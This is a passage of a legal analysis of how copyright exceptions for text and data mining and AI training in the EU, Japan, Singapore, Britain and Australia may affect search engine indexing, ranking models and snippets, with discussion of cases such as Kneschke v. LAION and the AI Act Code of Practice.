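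Bibas's theory about a market for training data is the larger risk, because it could apply to the newspaper as well as the review site. Montgomery-Reeves did not mention such a market when she summarised the court's reasons, so a search company can argue that the decision depends on competition. If other courts adopted Bibas's theory without requiring competition, limits on training would look much more likely to spread to search.

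### What it means for a specialist

The danger is immediate for a specialist search engine that learns from a rival's material. Ross took an obvious approach for a small company, which was to find the organisation that had already matched questions with answers and train its model on those matches. After this ruling, a start-up that does the same without a licence and then competes with that organisation should expect to lose in the Third Circuit.

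It can still build the tool in other ways. Ross was already paying for lawyers to write memos, and they could have started from the opinions. If that had added half an hour to each memo, at $40 an hour, the extra cost would have been

25,000 × 0.5 × $40 = $500,000

which is a lot for a start-up but far from impossible. This fits the moderate version of the warning, in which restrictions on training make search more expensive for newcomers without making it illegal.

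Law is unusually easy for this, though, because court opinions are free for anyone to use. In medicine, publishers own many of the articles as well as the abstracts and subject labels that would help to train a search tool, and some run search tools of their own. A newcomer that turned to the source documents instead might need a licence for those too, quite possibly from the company it wanted to compete with.

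## European Union law: is indexing a form of text and data mining?

European Union law has no general defence like American fair use, under which a judge can excuse a search engine's copying even though no statute mentions search engines. It gives copyright owners control over nearly all copying, including temporary and partial copies, and lists exceptions, none of which mentions search engines. A company that indexes the web in Europe therefore has to fit its copying under an exception that legislators wrote for another purpose. An obvious candidate is the exception for text and data mining (TDM), which AI developers also rely on.

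### The definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually known as the Copyright Directive, defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" in digital form to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

Building a keyword index fits these words easily enough. The software generates information from page 1 of the three-page web, such as the fact that "bridge" is the sixth word. *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts search engine indexing as TDM without giving reasons.

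The literal reading is probably the better one, although one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, can be cited against it. The recital connects mining with "gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends", and an index entry recording that page 1 contains "bridge" only helps people find the page. But a recital can help to explain an article and cannot override it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not settled the matter.

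The trained ranking model fits the definition better than the index does, because a model that learns that "shut" and "closed" appear in similar sentences has found a correlation. Under American law, by contrast, the keyword index is easier to defend than the ranking model.

Lawyers disagree about whether training the model behind an AI answer counts as text and data mining (TDM). Showing the finished answer to a user does not count as mining, and neither does showing a snippet, because displaying text to people is not a way of analysing it. The TDM exceptions permit reproduction, and extraction from databases, but not making works available to the public. Even if indexing is mining, a search engine needs some other legal ground for the snippet it shows beside a link.

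### Articles 3 and 4

The directive contains two TDM exceptions. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep their copies securely, for example to check results later. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that Article 7 makes contract terms that override the exception unenforceable.

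Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, but on stricter terms. The miner may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, which is a difficulty for a search engine that stores pages to produce snippets. The works must be "lawfully accessible", and the owner must not have expressly reserved their use "in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Article 7 does not protect Article 4 users from contracts that forbid mining.

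Lawful access is easy to establish for most web pages, because the recitals extend it to content that is freely available online, but it is less clear for pirated copies. Anyone can view a stolen photograph on an open website, but its owner never agreed to its being posted there. The American court in *Perfect 10* excused Google for indexing such photographs, and Article 4 has no obvious equivalent to that ruling.

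Google's indexing can only come under Article 4, but a non-profit search engine might be able to use Article 3. OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of European research institutions, is building an open index of the web. The group would still have to show that it copies pages for scientific research, and not simply to run a public service.

### How an opt-out aimed at AI could reach search

Suppose that the newspaper behind page 1 wants readers to find its story through search engines but does not want anyone to train a chatbot on it. One published protocol for opting out lets the newspaper's server send this line with the page:

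```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

The number 1 means the owner reserves the right to mine the page. The newspaper was thinking of chatbots, but if indexing is also mining, the search engine loses its permission under Article 4 too. It then has to drop the page or find another legal basis for copying it.

The directive's recitals provide that "other uses should not be affected" when an owner reserves mining rights. This may help search engines, but only if indexing is not itself mining. A search company cannot easily rely on Article 4 until an owner opts out and then argue that its indexing was never mining.

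A better solution is to read each opt-out as narrowly as the owner wrote it. An owner who may reserve all mining can presumably reserve just one kind, such as generative training. The Amsterdam District Court took a similar approach in 2024, when Dutch newspaper publishers sued HowardsHome, a company that monitors news sites for business clients. The publishers had used robots.txt to disallow a few named AI crawlers, and the court did not accept that as an opt-out against HowardsHome's own crawler. This is only a first-instance ruling, but it left the mining exception intact for a service much like search.

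The narrow reading does not help a search engine when the notice itself is general, as the one-line example is. Such an opt-out removes the Article 4 defence, so the search engine must rely on other grounds, but it does not by itself forbid indexing.

### Temporary copying

The EU's 2001 copyright directive exempts certain temporary copies. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice set out five conditions, all of which a copy must meet:

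1. It is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
4. Its only purpose is to let an intermediary transmit a work over a network, or to enable a lawful use.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

Infopaq monitored the Danish press by scanning newspaper articles, converting the images to text, searching for a client's keyword and printing each match with the five words on either side. The Court held that copying even eleven words could infringe copyright if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The printout also did not qualify for the exception for temporary copies, because it lasted until somebody chose to throw it away. In a second ruling, in 2012, the Court accepted that the earlier steps, such as scanning, could qualify.

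A 2014 case concerned Meltwater, the news-monitoring company that had lost to the Associated Press in New York a year earlier. The Court of Justice held that the copies on a reader's screen and in the browser's cache were exempt. The ruling protects people who read websites, but the Court was not asked about Meltwater's own database, for which the company had taken a licence.

The exemption is therefore of limited use to a search engine. It may cover a page held in a crawler's memory for a second, but almost certainly not one that the engine stores until its next visit. In the LAION case, discussed below, the District Court of Hamburg refused the exemption even for pictures that the defendant deleted after analysing them, because downloading them was a deliberate step and not a by-product. Most crawling is also deliberate. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that the exemption did not cover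 streaming films from pirate sources, so it is unlikely to cover pirated photographs.

*Infopaq* helps search engines defend the finished index. The Court said that single words are not protected, so a row recording that "bridge" appears on pages 1 and 2 takes nothing that belongs to either author. That reasoning does not cover the full copies that the engine needs to make the row, or any index complete enough to reconstruct the pages.

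### Implied consent

In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found a more practical basis for search. An artist had put pictures of her work on her website, and Google's image search showed them as thumbnails. The court held that Google was making the pictures available to the public and that no copyright exception applied. But the artist had left her site open to search engines when she could have blocked them technically, and the court treated this as consent to the usual thumbnails. Objecting in words did not withdraw that consent while the site stayed open.

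The court extended the principle in 2011. If an owner has allowed somebody to post a picture online without blocking search engines, that consent also covers thumbnails of copies that other sites posted illegally, because a crawler cannot distinguish authorised copies from illegal ones. This goes further than the implied licence in *Field v. Google*, which depended on what one website owner knew and did.

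On this reasoning, an owner who opts out of mining but leaves the site open to search crawlers probably still consents to indexing. The German test depends on how the owner's conduct appears to a search company, and this owner appears to want search without training. The answer would be different for a site whose machine-readable notice refused all automated copying.

Consent is a weaker legal basis outside Germany. In a 2016 case about out-of-print books, the Court of Justice accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only under strict conditions, including that the author actually be informed of the future use. A court could reasonably say that everyone with a website knows about search engines, but that is harder to say of a ranking model that learns from the page's wording, and harder still of a chatbot.

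Like Company, a Hungarian publisher suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the publisher says it consented to search indexing but not to reuse in Gemini's answers. This is rather encouraging for search engines, because even a publisher suing Google accepts that it agreed to indexing.

### Links and short extracts

European law on links favours search engines, but it solves only part of the problem. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a link to a work that is freely available online needs no permission, because it does not reach a new public. In *GS Media* (2016), it made an exception for people who knowingly link to pirated works, and presumed that anyone linking for profit knows the works are pirated. That presumption would have seriously harmed commercial search engines, which cannot check billions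 of links. In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to them in a case about thumbnails of photographs that had leaked from a password-protected site.

All these rulings concern making works available to the public. They do not decide whether an engine may copy a page to find out whether it is worth linking to. The Court of Justice has come closest to that question in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), which concerned a search engine that indexed another company's database of job advertisements. The EU gives database makers a right separate from copyright, and the Court treated the indexing as extraction under that right. But it allowed the maker to stop the indexing only if the indexing threatened the maker's chance of recovering its investment. This test resembles the market test in fair use and would protect most general search engines, but it applies only to the database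 right.

Article 15 of the Copyright Directive also gives press publishers the right to control whether online services copy their publications or make them available. The right does not cover hyperlinks, "individual words or very short extracts", or the facts in a story. It expires two years after publication, counted from the following 1 January, so the right in a story published in March 2026 lasts until the end of 2028.

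The directive does not define a very short extract. A six-word page 1 is short by any standard, but a snippet showing all of it would leave readers no reason to click. Under the recitals, courts should not read the exclusion so broadly that the right loses its effect. National laws add to the uncertainty. *Ai act stories*, a Techdirt collection by Moody and Masnick, quotes a 2026 report by Communia, which campaigns for wider public access to works. The report found that many member states had not fully implemented the limits on Article 15, and that some do not apply existing copyright exceptions to it. In those countries, a search engine could have a defence against a claim by the journalist who wrote a story but not against one by the newspaper that published it.

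A recent opinion on Belgium's version of the right makes the question of extracts more important. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises the opinion of Maciej Szpunar, one of the independent lawyers who advise the judges. He thinks when a service reuses an article already on the publisher's own site, that is a separate use, which the publisher may refuse or allow for free. On this view, a search engine would need permission for anything beyond a link and a very short extract, but would not always have to pay.

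No single legal ground covers everything a search engine does, from crawling pages to showing results. These rules give the results users see a fairly secure basis. The stored pages behind them rely on implied consent or Article 4, and rightsholders can opt out of Article 4.

### Is generative training mining at all?

In a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober made the best-known case against treating generative AI training as text and data mining. They argue that mining extracts the semantic information in a text, while generative training also absorbs syntax, the way the author put the words together. They add that legislators in 2019 were not thinking of models that generate text, and that the output of such models competes with the works used to train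 them.

Article 7 also requires that the TDM exceptions not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A court could use this test to treat a chatbot differently from a keyword index, even if both involve mining, because the index brings readers to the page.

The distinction between semantics and syntax is less useful for protecting search. A keyword index stores the positions of words, not their meanings, and BERT, which Google uses in ranking, learned from how people put words together. If a process that exploits the arrangement of words is not text and data mining, the ranking model is likely to fall outside the definition, and the index may too.

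João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, instead places AI training within the TDM exceptions. The definition covers "any" automated analysis, and a model's weights record correlations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. Dornis and Stober's supporters can answer that some steps in building a model, such as filtering the data, are mining even if the training itself is not. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar also considers training generally permitted under the exception. Hoffmann (2025) is less certain in *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law and Generative Content's Relevance*, finding that the exception has not easily kept pace with the technology.

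If a court accepted Dornis and Stober's argument that AI training is not text and data mining, opt-outs could become less dangerous for search. Developers would need licences whether or not a site had opted out, so owners would have less reason to post general mining notices that might also apply to search engines. The risk to search would come instead from the court's reasons for excluding training.

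### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading case concerns a dataset, not a finished model. LAION, a German non-profit association, built the dataset by downloading captioned images and using software to check that each one matched its caption. It then published the links and captions. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued over the download of one of his pictures.

The District Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024. It relied on Germany's implementation of Article 3, because LAION was doing research. It doubted that Article 4 would have helped LAION, because the stock agency's terms of use barred automated programs. The terms were in ordinary English, which the court was inclined to accept as machine-readable, since software can now understand it.

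The Higher Regional Court upheld the result on appeal in December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* describes the ruling as going significantly further. The court held that Article 4 also protected LAION. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the judges found that a natural-language opt-out was not machine-readable, and that LAION could also use Article 3 even though commercial developers might train on its dataset, because those developers had no decisive influence over LAION. heise online's *AI Training* adds that owners cannot opt out of the research exception.

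The ruling on machine-readability also matters for search engines, because the agency's terms barred bots for any purpose and gave indexing as one example. Many websites have similar boilerplate, often ones that want to appear in search results. If such terms were a valid opt-out, search engines could not rely on Article 4 for any of those sites, even though the owners never intended that. Requiring a machine-readable signal avoids many of these unintended opt-outs. However, the appeal court judged readability by the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy, so the same terms might be a valid opt-out today.

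The case is also weaker evidence about training than its reputation suggests. Comparing a picture with its caption simply shows whether they match, and a court can call that mining without deciding whether the later training of an image generator is mining too. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) is right that European courts had mostly treated AI training as TDM, but a month earlier a Munich court had only partly agreed, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. It accepted that the exception covered assembling the training data, but not that it covered the lyrics memorised in the model, because storing them went beyond preparing an analysis.

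A ranking model would probably pass the Munich test. It may have memorised some sentences, but if it produces only scores, it is hard to see how anyone could extract the sentences.

Kneschke took his case to the Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported six days later that the judges were poised to refer questions about mining, opt-outs and research to the Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. A referral would probably mean a long wait, since Like Company's case reached the Court of Justice in spring 2025 and the judges there began deliberating only in November 2026.

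### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including ways to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission could start enforcing the rules a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

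This duty does not apply to a keyword index, and it is unlikely to apply to an ordinary ranking model. The criteria in the Commission's guidelines are that a model used more than 10²³ computing operations in training and can generate text, speech, images or video. The original BERT used far fewer operations and is not used to generate text. A ranking model's developer must still respect opt-outs if it relies on Article 4, but the AI Act does not add to that obligation.

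Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing the Commission's 2025 Code of Practice. Its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, commits signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs. Measure 1.3(5) also encourages signatories that provide or control a search engine to "take appropriate measures" to ensure that respecting an opt-out from mining and AI training "does not directly lead to adverse effects on the indexing" of the content, domain or web address concerned.

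The clause addresses the right problem, because it discourages Google from removing page 1 from its index in response to the newspaper's refusal to allow training. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) gives exclusion as an example of the effects the clause discourages.

But the clause has little force. The drafters used "commit" for the promises about robots.txt and other opt-outs in the rest of Measure 1.3, but chose "encouraged" here. The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect harm, such as lower visibility after a redesign of the results page. The code is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) points out, although Google and Microsoft, which run the two largest Western search engines, signed it. The technology trade group CCIA nevertheless complained of "specific requirements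 for search engines", according to Piracy Monitor's *EU’s AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*, though it is hard to see what the clause requires.

The clause also does not make indexing lawful. The chapter leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts. But the clause suggests that the drafters expected search engines to keep indexing pages whose owners had opted out of mining. That expectation makes sense only if indexing is not mining, owners can opt out of training alone, or search has another legal basis. The drafters did not choose between these explanations.

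### Proposals for reform

The European Parliament began work on copyright and generative AI in 2025, with a draft report by Axel Voss, a German member. Voss proposed payment for copyright owners, detailed disclosure of the works used in training, and a register of opt-outs at the EU's intellectual property office. If a developer failed to disclose what it had used, courts would presume that it had used the owner's work. In March 2026, Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that again called for payment and transparency, but only the Commission can propose legislation.

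These proposals target generative AI, so most of them would not affect a keyword index. Only the register could affect search, depending on its design. If owners could record "no generative training", search companies would have clear evidence that indexing was still acceptable. If the register offered only a yes or no to text and data mining, it would repeat the ambiguity of Article 4 across the EU.

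The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in Like Company's case warns of another risk in reform through the courts. A rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service and creators still lack control and a fair share of the money. A European search start-up that needed licences to train its ranking model would also be at a disadvantage to those multinationals.

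The Commission has moved more slowly than Parliament. In December 2025 it began consulting on which machine-readable opt-outs AI developers should have to recognise. The Copyright Directive also provides for a general review from June 2026, and in September 2026 Preiss reported that policymakers were still considering whether the law needed reform. Agreed signals that separate training from indexing would help search, but they would leave courts without guidance on older notices that reserve all mining. A short amendment to Article 4 could give that guidance by stating that a reservation does not apply to indexing for search unless the owner expressly includes it.

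## Exceptions weighed in Japan, Singapore, Britain, Australia and India

Japan has a copyright exception written for search engines, which European Union law lacks. Singapore's exception for computer analysis covers only part of what a search engine does. Britain, Australia and India have no exception for commercial AI training, and each has recently had to consider whether to create one.

### Japan

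Japanese law has no general fair use defence, so copying is lawful only if the owner agrees or a specific exception covers it. In the early years of the web, no exception clearly covered the copies of pages that a search engine stores, and companies offering search in Japan reportedly kept their servers abroad. In 2009 Japan's parliament added two exceptions to the Copyright Act, which took effect in January 2010.

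Japan's Article 47-6 let search companies copy web pages and show copies to the public alongside the pages' addresses, as far as the service required, so it covered both the stored page and the snippet. Companies had to respect refusals such as those in robots.txt, and had to stop showing their copy of a page once they learned that the page infringed copyright. American courts had reached similar results for thumbnails and cached pages, but only case by case.

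Article 47-7 allowed anyone, including companies, to copy large numbers of works to extract their words, sounds or images and compare, classify or otherwise analyse them statistically by computer. It was an early text and data mining (TDM) exception. The Diet passed it at the same time as the exception for search, and evidently thought a search engine needed more than permission to analyse works, probably because a search engine also shows people part of what it copies.

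The division was not exact. Kitsuregawa and Makino, in *ITの進展と法制度の非想定領域*, published in the journal of Japan's AI society, credit both provisions in their title with making search engines legal. That makes sense, since a search engine has to analyse pages as well as store and display them.

Japan's Diet replaced both articles with broader ones in 2018. The country had been debating a general clause on exceptions since 2007, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, but the provisions that took effect in 2019 differ widely from American fair use.

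Japan's Article 30-4 permits any use of a work that is not meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Reading a novel for pleasure or a news story to find out what happened counts as enjoyment, but running the story through a program that counts its words does not. The article gives computer analysis as an example of a permitted use and no longer requires the analysis to be statistical, which removed a doubt about whether modern machine learning qualified.

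The permission does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Nagaoka, a deputy commissioner for cultural affairs, told a Diet committee in April 2018 that copying a database made for data analysis would breach this limit, according to STORIA Law's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*. The firm also concludes that whatever the old Article 47-7 allowed remains lawful.

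Search again got a separate provision, Article 47-5. An official report in 2017 had sorted exceptions into three layers by how much they might harm owners. STORIA Law places Article 30-4 in the first layer, for uses that normally do no harm. Article 47-5 belongs in the second, for uses that might do a little harm. It lets a search service make the copies it needs to prepare its index and show the public a small part of a work with the results. Whether the part is small enough depends on such things as its length, its share of the whole work and, for pictures, the resolution. The article also covers searches of books and broadcasts, which the 2009 exception for web addresses did not.

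In the three-page web, a search company could therefore store page 1, list its words and show an extract, though probably not all six words.

AI answers are harder to fit within Japan's exceptions. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Japanese guidance interprets Article 30-4 as not covering the generation of material similar to protected works, including through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or the use of material that an owner has restricted with tools such as robots.txt. The guidance itself is more conditional about restricted material, and ties that exclusion to cases where the owner seems likely to sell the material as a dataset. A developer whose AI answers quote only a little of each source can still try to rely on Article 47-5.

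Japan's copyright law is good evidence that legislators can write separate rules for search and AI training. If the Diet excluded generative training from Article 30-4, Article 47-5 would still protect a search engine's keyword index and snippets. Protection for its trained ranking model would be less certain, although a company could argue that training the model is part of preparing the search service.

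But Japan's experience also supports part of the warning about search. Its legislators thought search engines needed an exception because ordinary copyright law would otherwise forbid what the engines do. In a country with neither fair use nor a search exception, a change to the data-mining rules could therefore harm search even if nobody intended it to.

### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 came into force a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Second Minister for Law, Edwin Tong, told parliament that people could use the Act's new exception to train AI programs or analyse large databases without asking each copyright owner for permission, whether or not their purpose was commercial.

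Section 243 defines "computational data analysis" as including two activities. The first is using a program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, which describes building a keyword index fairly well. The second is using a work as an example of a type of information to improve how a program handles that type. The statute's illustration is training a program to recognise images, and training a ranking model on web pages is much the same.

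The Singapore Academy of Law, in *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026), sets out the five conditions that section 244 attaches to copying:

1. The copier makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
2. The copier does not use the copy for anything else.
3. The copier does not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify the results or for collaborative research or study.
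4. The copier had lawful access to the material.
5. The material was not itself an infringing copy, with an exception for copiers who did not know that it was.

The second and third conditions are a problem for search. An engine that stores a page to build its index and then takes a snippet from the same copy is using that copy for something besides analysis and supplying at least part of it to the searcher. A cautious company could keep separate copies for analysis and display, but the exception would cover only the analysis copy. For the snippets, a search company would have to rely on Singapore's fair use defence, which is similar to the American one.

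The third condition would also rule out an archive like Common Crawl, which gives its copies to anyone. The Academy worries about the more ordinary case of a company that lacks the skills to do the analysis and hires a specialist. It recommends letting the company give the specialist copies for that purpose. This would also help a small search firm that wanted a contractor to train its ranking model.

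The fifth condition would protect a company whose crawler unknowingly copies a stolen photograph, whereas the EU's Article 4 has no such rule.

Tong also told parliament that computational analysis "does not make use of the expressive nature of the works". If courts read that limit into the statute, ranking models would risk falling outside the exception, because they learn from how people put words together. The Academy thinks the statute contains no such limit. It points out that authors express themselves through word choice, word order and grammar, so a program could hardly analyse a text without using its expression. The Academy's reading seems right, especially as the statute gives training on images as an example of computational analysis.

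Owners in Singapore cannot opt out. Section 187 voids contract terms that exclude or restrict the analysis the Act permits. Tong argued that owners could otherwise use contracts to drastically reduce the benefit of the exception. The Academy notes that robots.txt does not count as an access control under the Act, and it considered whether the law should enforce such signals anyway. Enforcing them would let owners control copying while keeping their pages public, and bots can read them more easily than contracts. But sites might refuse AI training by default, and the Academy thinks it would be strange to enforce a refusal in a text file when the same refusal in a contract would be void.

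Owners can still control access, because a copier who bypasses a paywall does not have lawful access. The government later declined to relax this rule for data analysis despite proposals from technology companies, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports.

The Academy also wants the Act to treat access in breach of a contract as unlawful. This could unintentionally affect search engines, because many websites' terms forbid all automated access. A court might see such a term as a legitimate rule about access or as an indirect ban on analysis, which section 187 would make void. The Academy acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish. Search engines face less risk on open websites, where no one has clicked "I agree" and there may be no contract to breach.

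The Academy discusses search engines only briefly, mainly to explain what crawlers are traditionally used for. The statute defines analysis broadly enough to allow much of what search engines do, but it does not address the copies they show to users.

### Britain's narrow exceptions

Britain has no fair use defence either. Since 2014, its copyright statute has let people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A separate exception, which came from EU law, covers temporary copies. The British Copyright Council told the government that this exception does not remove the need for licences for "commercial crawling and database compilation and storage of works" linked to generative AI. Commercial search engines also crawl, compile and store works, so on the Council's reading the exception would probably not cover them.

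In 2022 the British government proposed extending the research exception to text and data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out. Creative industries objected, and the government dropped the plan in early 2023. The Earl of Devon, a copyright litigator, later told the House of Lords that he belonged to a parliamentary group that had lobbied successfully against it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025), a transcript of the debate.

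The next government tried again in December 2024. Its consultation offered four options, and it preferred the last:

- leave the law alone;
- strengthen copyright so that AI developers always need a licence;
- create a broad exception for data mining;
- create a similar exception from which owners can opt out.

Either exception would have strengthened the legal basis for search indexing in Britain, because both covered data mining for any purpose and a search company could have argued that indexing counts as mining.

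The consultation drew 11,520 responses. The UK Government reports that 81 per cent preferred stronger copyright, 10 per cent preferred no change, and 3 per cent supported the government's own proposal. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because many people sent template answers written by campaigning organisations.

### The Lords' web crawler clauses

While the consultation was open, the House of Lords was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer, proposed clauses on AI and copyright. The Lords passed them by 145 votes to 126, Press Gazette reported.

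The clauses named web crawlers throughout, which makes them a useful test of whether a measure aimed at AI would also catch search. Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces the version that came before the House of Commons on 7 May. Ministers would have had to regulate "operators of web crawlers and general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models" if their services had a connection to Britain. The new clauses did not define a web crawler. For a search engine with no generative model, their likely effects were these:

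| Duty | Effect on a plain search engine |
|---|---|
| Comply with UK copyright law, wherever the copying takes place | Applies, on a literal reading |
| Publish each crawler's name, owner and purposes, and who receives its data | Applies |
| Use different crawlers for search indexing, training general-purpose models and RAG | Little to separate |
| Ensure that an owner who excludes a crawler does not become harder to find in a search engine | Applies, but impossible to meet if the owner excludes the search crawler itself |
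| Disclose the material used to train general-purpose models | Probably nothing to disclose |

The duty to name crawlers would have required little work, and established search engines already publish most of that information. The duty on findability was badly worded but easy to fix. HSF Kramer's *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) describes the Lords' aim as stopping companies from downranking or removing content whose owners refuse scraping for AI, and ministers could have written the regulations to match that aim.

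Of the proposed duties, the duty to comply with British copyright law was the one that could have harmed search companies. If a search company's crawler on servers in Oregon copies a page from a Leeds newspaper's website, the copying currently happens in the United States, and the company can defend it as fair use. The clause would have applied British law "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. British law has no fair use defence and no exception for a commercial index, so the company would have had to argue that the newspaper had consented by leaving its site open to search crawlers.

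That argument would probably work for most newspapers but would be weaker for a photograph posted without the photographer's permission. The clauses would also have allowed owners to sue directly and the data protection regulator to impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

Despite this literal reading, ministers could have left plain search engines out of the regulations, because the clause's explanatory note referred to "all stages of AI development" and its more detailed provisions were all about AI models. The phrase "operators of web crawlers and general-purpose" models might also mean only companies that run both, which would exclude a small search engine without a general-purpose model, but not Google or Microsoft.

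Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, written for the Commons committee, explained that separating crawlers would prevent content scraped for search from also being used to train AI. She clearly wanted search to continue. But she also wrote that the provisions would make "all web scrapers" linked to Britain obey the law, and a search crawler is a web scraper. Her main defence was that the clauses created no new property right and only made existing law enforceable. That gives search engines limited reassurance, because they do their copying outside Britain and so have had little need to find out what British law permits.

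So the wording would have covered search engines, at least until ministers narrowed it. Its drafters also included a duty meant to protect websites' place in search results, which suggests they were thinking about search but had not asked whether indexing itself was lawful in Britain.

It was unclear how the scheme would treat a model trained to rank search results. The clauses listed "web indexing for search engine results pages" as one purpose for a crawler and training a general-purpose model as another. A company that trained a small model to rank its results would presumably have counted that as indexing. If it used a large language model instead, it might have needed a second crawler to fetch the same pages.

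### Ministers' replies

Lord Vallance, answering for the government in the Lords, agreed with the aim of the crawler clauses but called it "premature" to choose specific solutions during the consultation. He said that developers do not train models only by crawling the web, that the duties might be disproportionate for small businesses and individuals, and that fixed rules might not keep up with new web standards. These objections concern timing and flexibility more than search. He also warned that if Britain had the strictest copyright law in the world, developers would train abroad and might not offer their models in Britain.

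Japan's and Singapore's exceptions both have limits, so Vallance oversimplified when he told peers that the two countries put "few if any restrictions" on web crawling and data mining. The government later acknowledged that some respondents had made a similar criticism of its consultation.

The government removed the clauses at the bill's Commons committee stage in March 2025. According to DecisionMarketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues*, the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins then reintroduced them, and MPs voted them down. The Lords tried again with an amendment, which appears in UK Parliament's *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason*. Its heading referred to data used in AI models instead of to crawlers. That wording would have been a safer starting point for search. The Commons rejected a later version, saying it would involve public spending.

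The last disagreement was over a statement to the Commons, which MPs thought unnecessary. On 4 June Baroness Jones, the minister in the Lords, offered further amendments in its place, according to Parallel Parliament. The Act as passed contained none of the crawler duties, but it required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report.

### Britain's 2026 report

In its report of 18 March 2026, the British government said that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out and would not pursue a broad exception for now. It also decided against applying British copyright law to models trained abroad. A week earlier, a House of Lords committee had called for a licensing-first approach, no commercial mining exception and compulsory transparency about training material, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

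One part of the report supports a mild version of the warning about search. The government had asked whether to narrow the exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research so that AI developers could not exploit them. It decided not to, partly because technology firms and researchers rely on them "for many reasons unrelated to AI". The report does not mention search engines there, but the exception for temporary copies might cover the brief copies a crawler makes in memory.

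The report also describes a risk of permitting training. The government expected that a broad exception with no opt-out would lead more owners to put their work behind paywalls or other technical barriers, leaving less information freely available online. Search engines would then have less to index, even though the law allowed them to copy more. This prediction is reasonable because owners who cannot opt out of training can only prevent it by restricting access to their work.

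Britain's opt-out proposal dealt with search more neatly than the EU's mining exception does. The government expected some sites to block or admit crawlers according to their purpose, and would have accepted those blocks as opt-outs. A newspaper could have blocked a crawler that collects text for RAG while admitting one that builds a search index. This depends on companies using separate crawlers for each purpose, which was the idea behind one of Kidron's clauses. Copyright owners in the government's technical working group also asked in late 2025 for a way to tell crawlers apart by purpose.

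The government is still considering a narrower exception. One option would cover only science and research, which would exclude ordinary commercial search. Another, which an AI developer suggested, would put stricter conditions on generative uses than on non-generative ones. That would suit search much better, since both the keyword index and the trained ranking model would get the easier terms. The report focuses mostly on research and public-interest uses, and says that an exception limited to non-competing uses would be unlikely to cover summaries of news and other online content.

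For now the government proposes to gather more evidence, work with industry on good practice for transparency and technical standards, and watch the courts. The law for British search engines therefore remains as it was in 2022. It is doubtful whether that law allows them to build an index in Britain. The government says that if a RAG system downloads protected works in Britain, those copies require a licence or an exception. The same reasoning applies to a search index, though a site's apparent consent may often amount to a licence.

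### Australia

The Australian government announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining (TDM) exception. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had raised the idea a few months earlier. The UK Government notes that Australia will keep working with the creative and AI industries on issues that matter to both.

This decision could hardly damage search, because it didn't take away any permission that search engines had. It was a refusal to create an exception for AI, whereas people who warn about the effects of limits on training are usually worried that lawmakers or courts will narrow an exception that search already uses.

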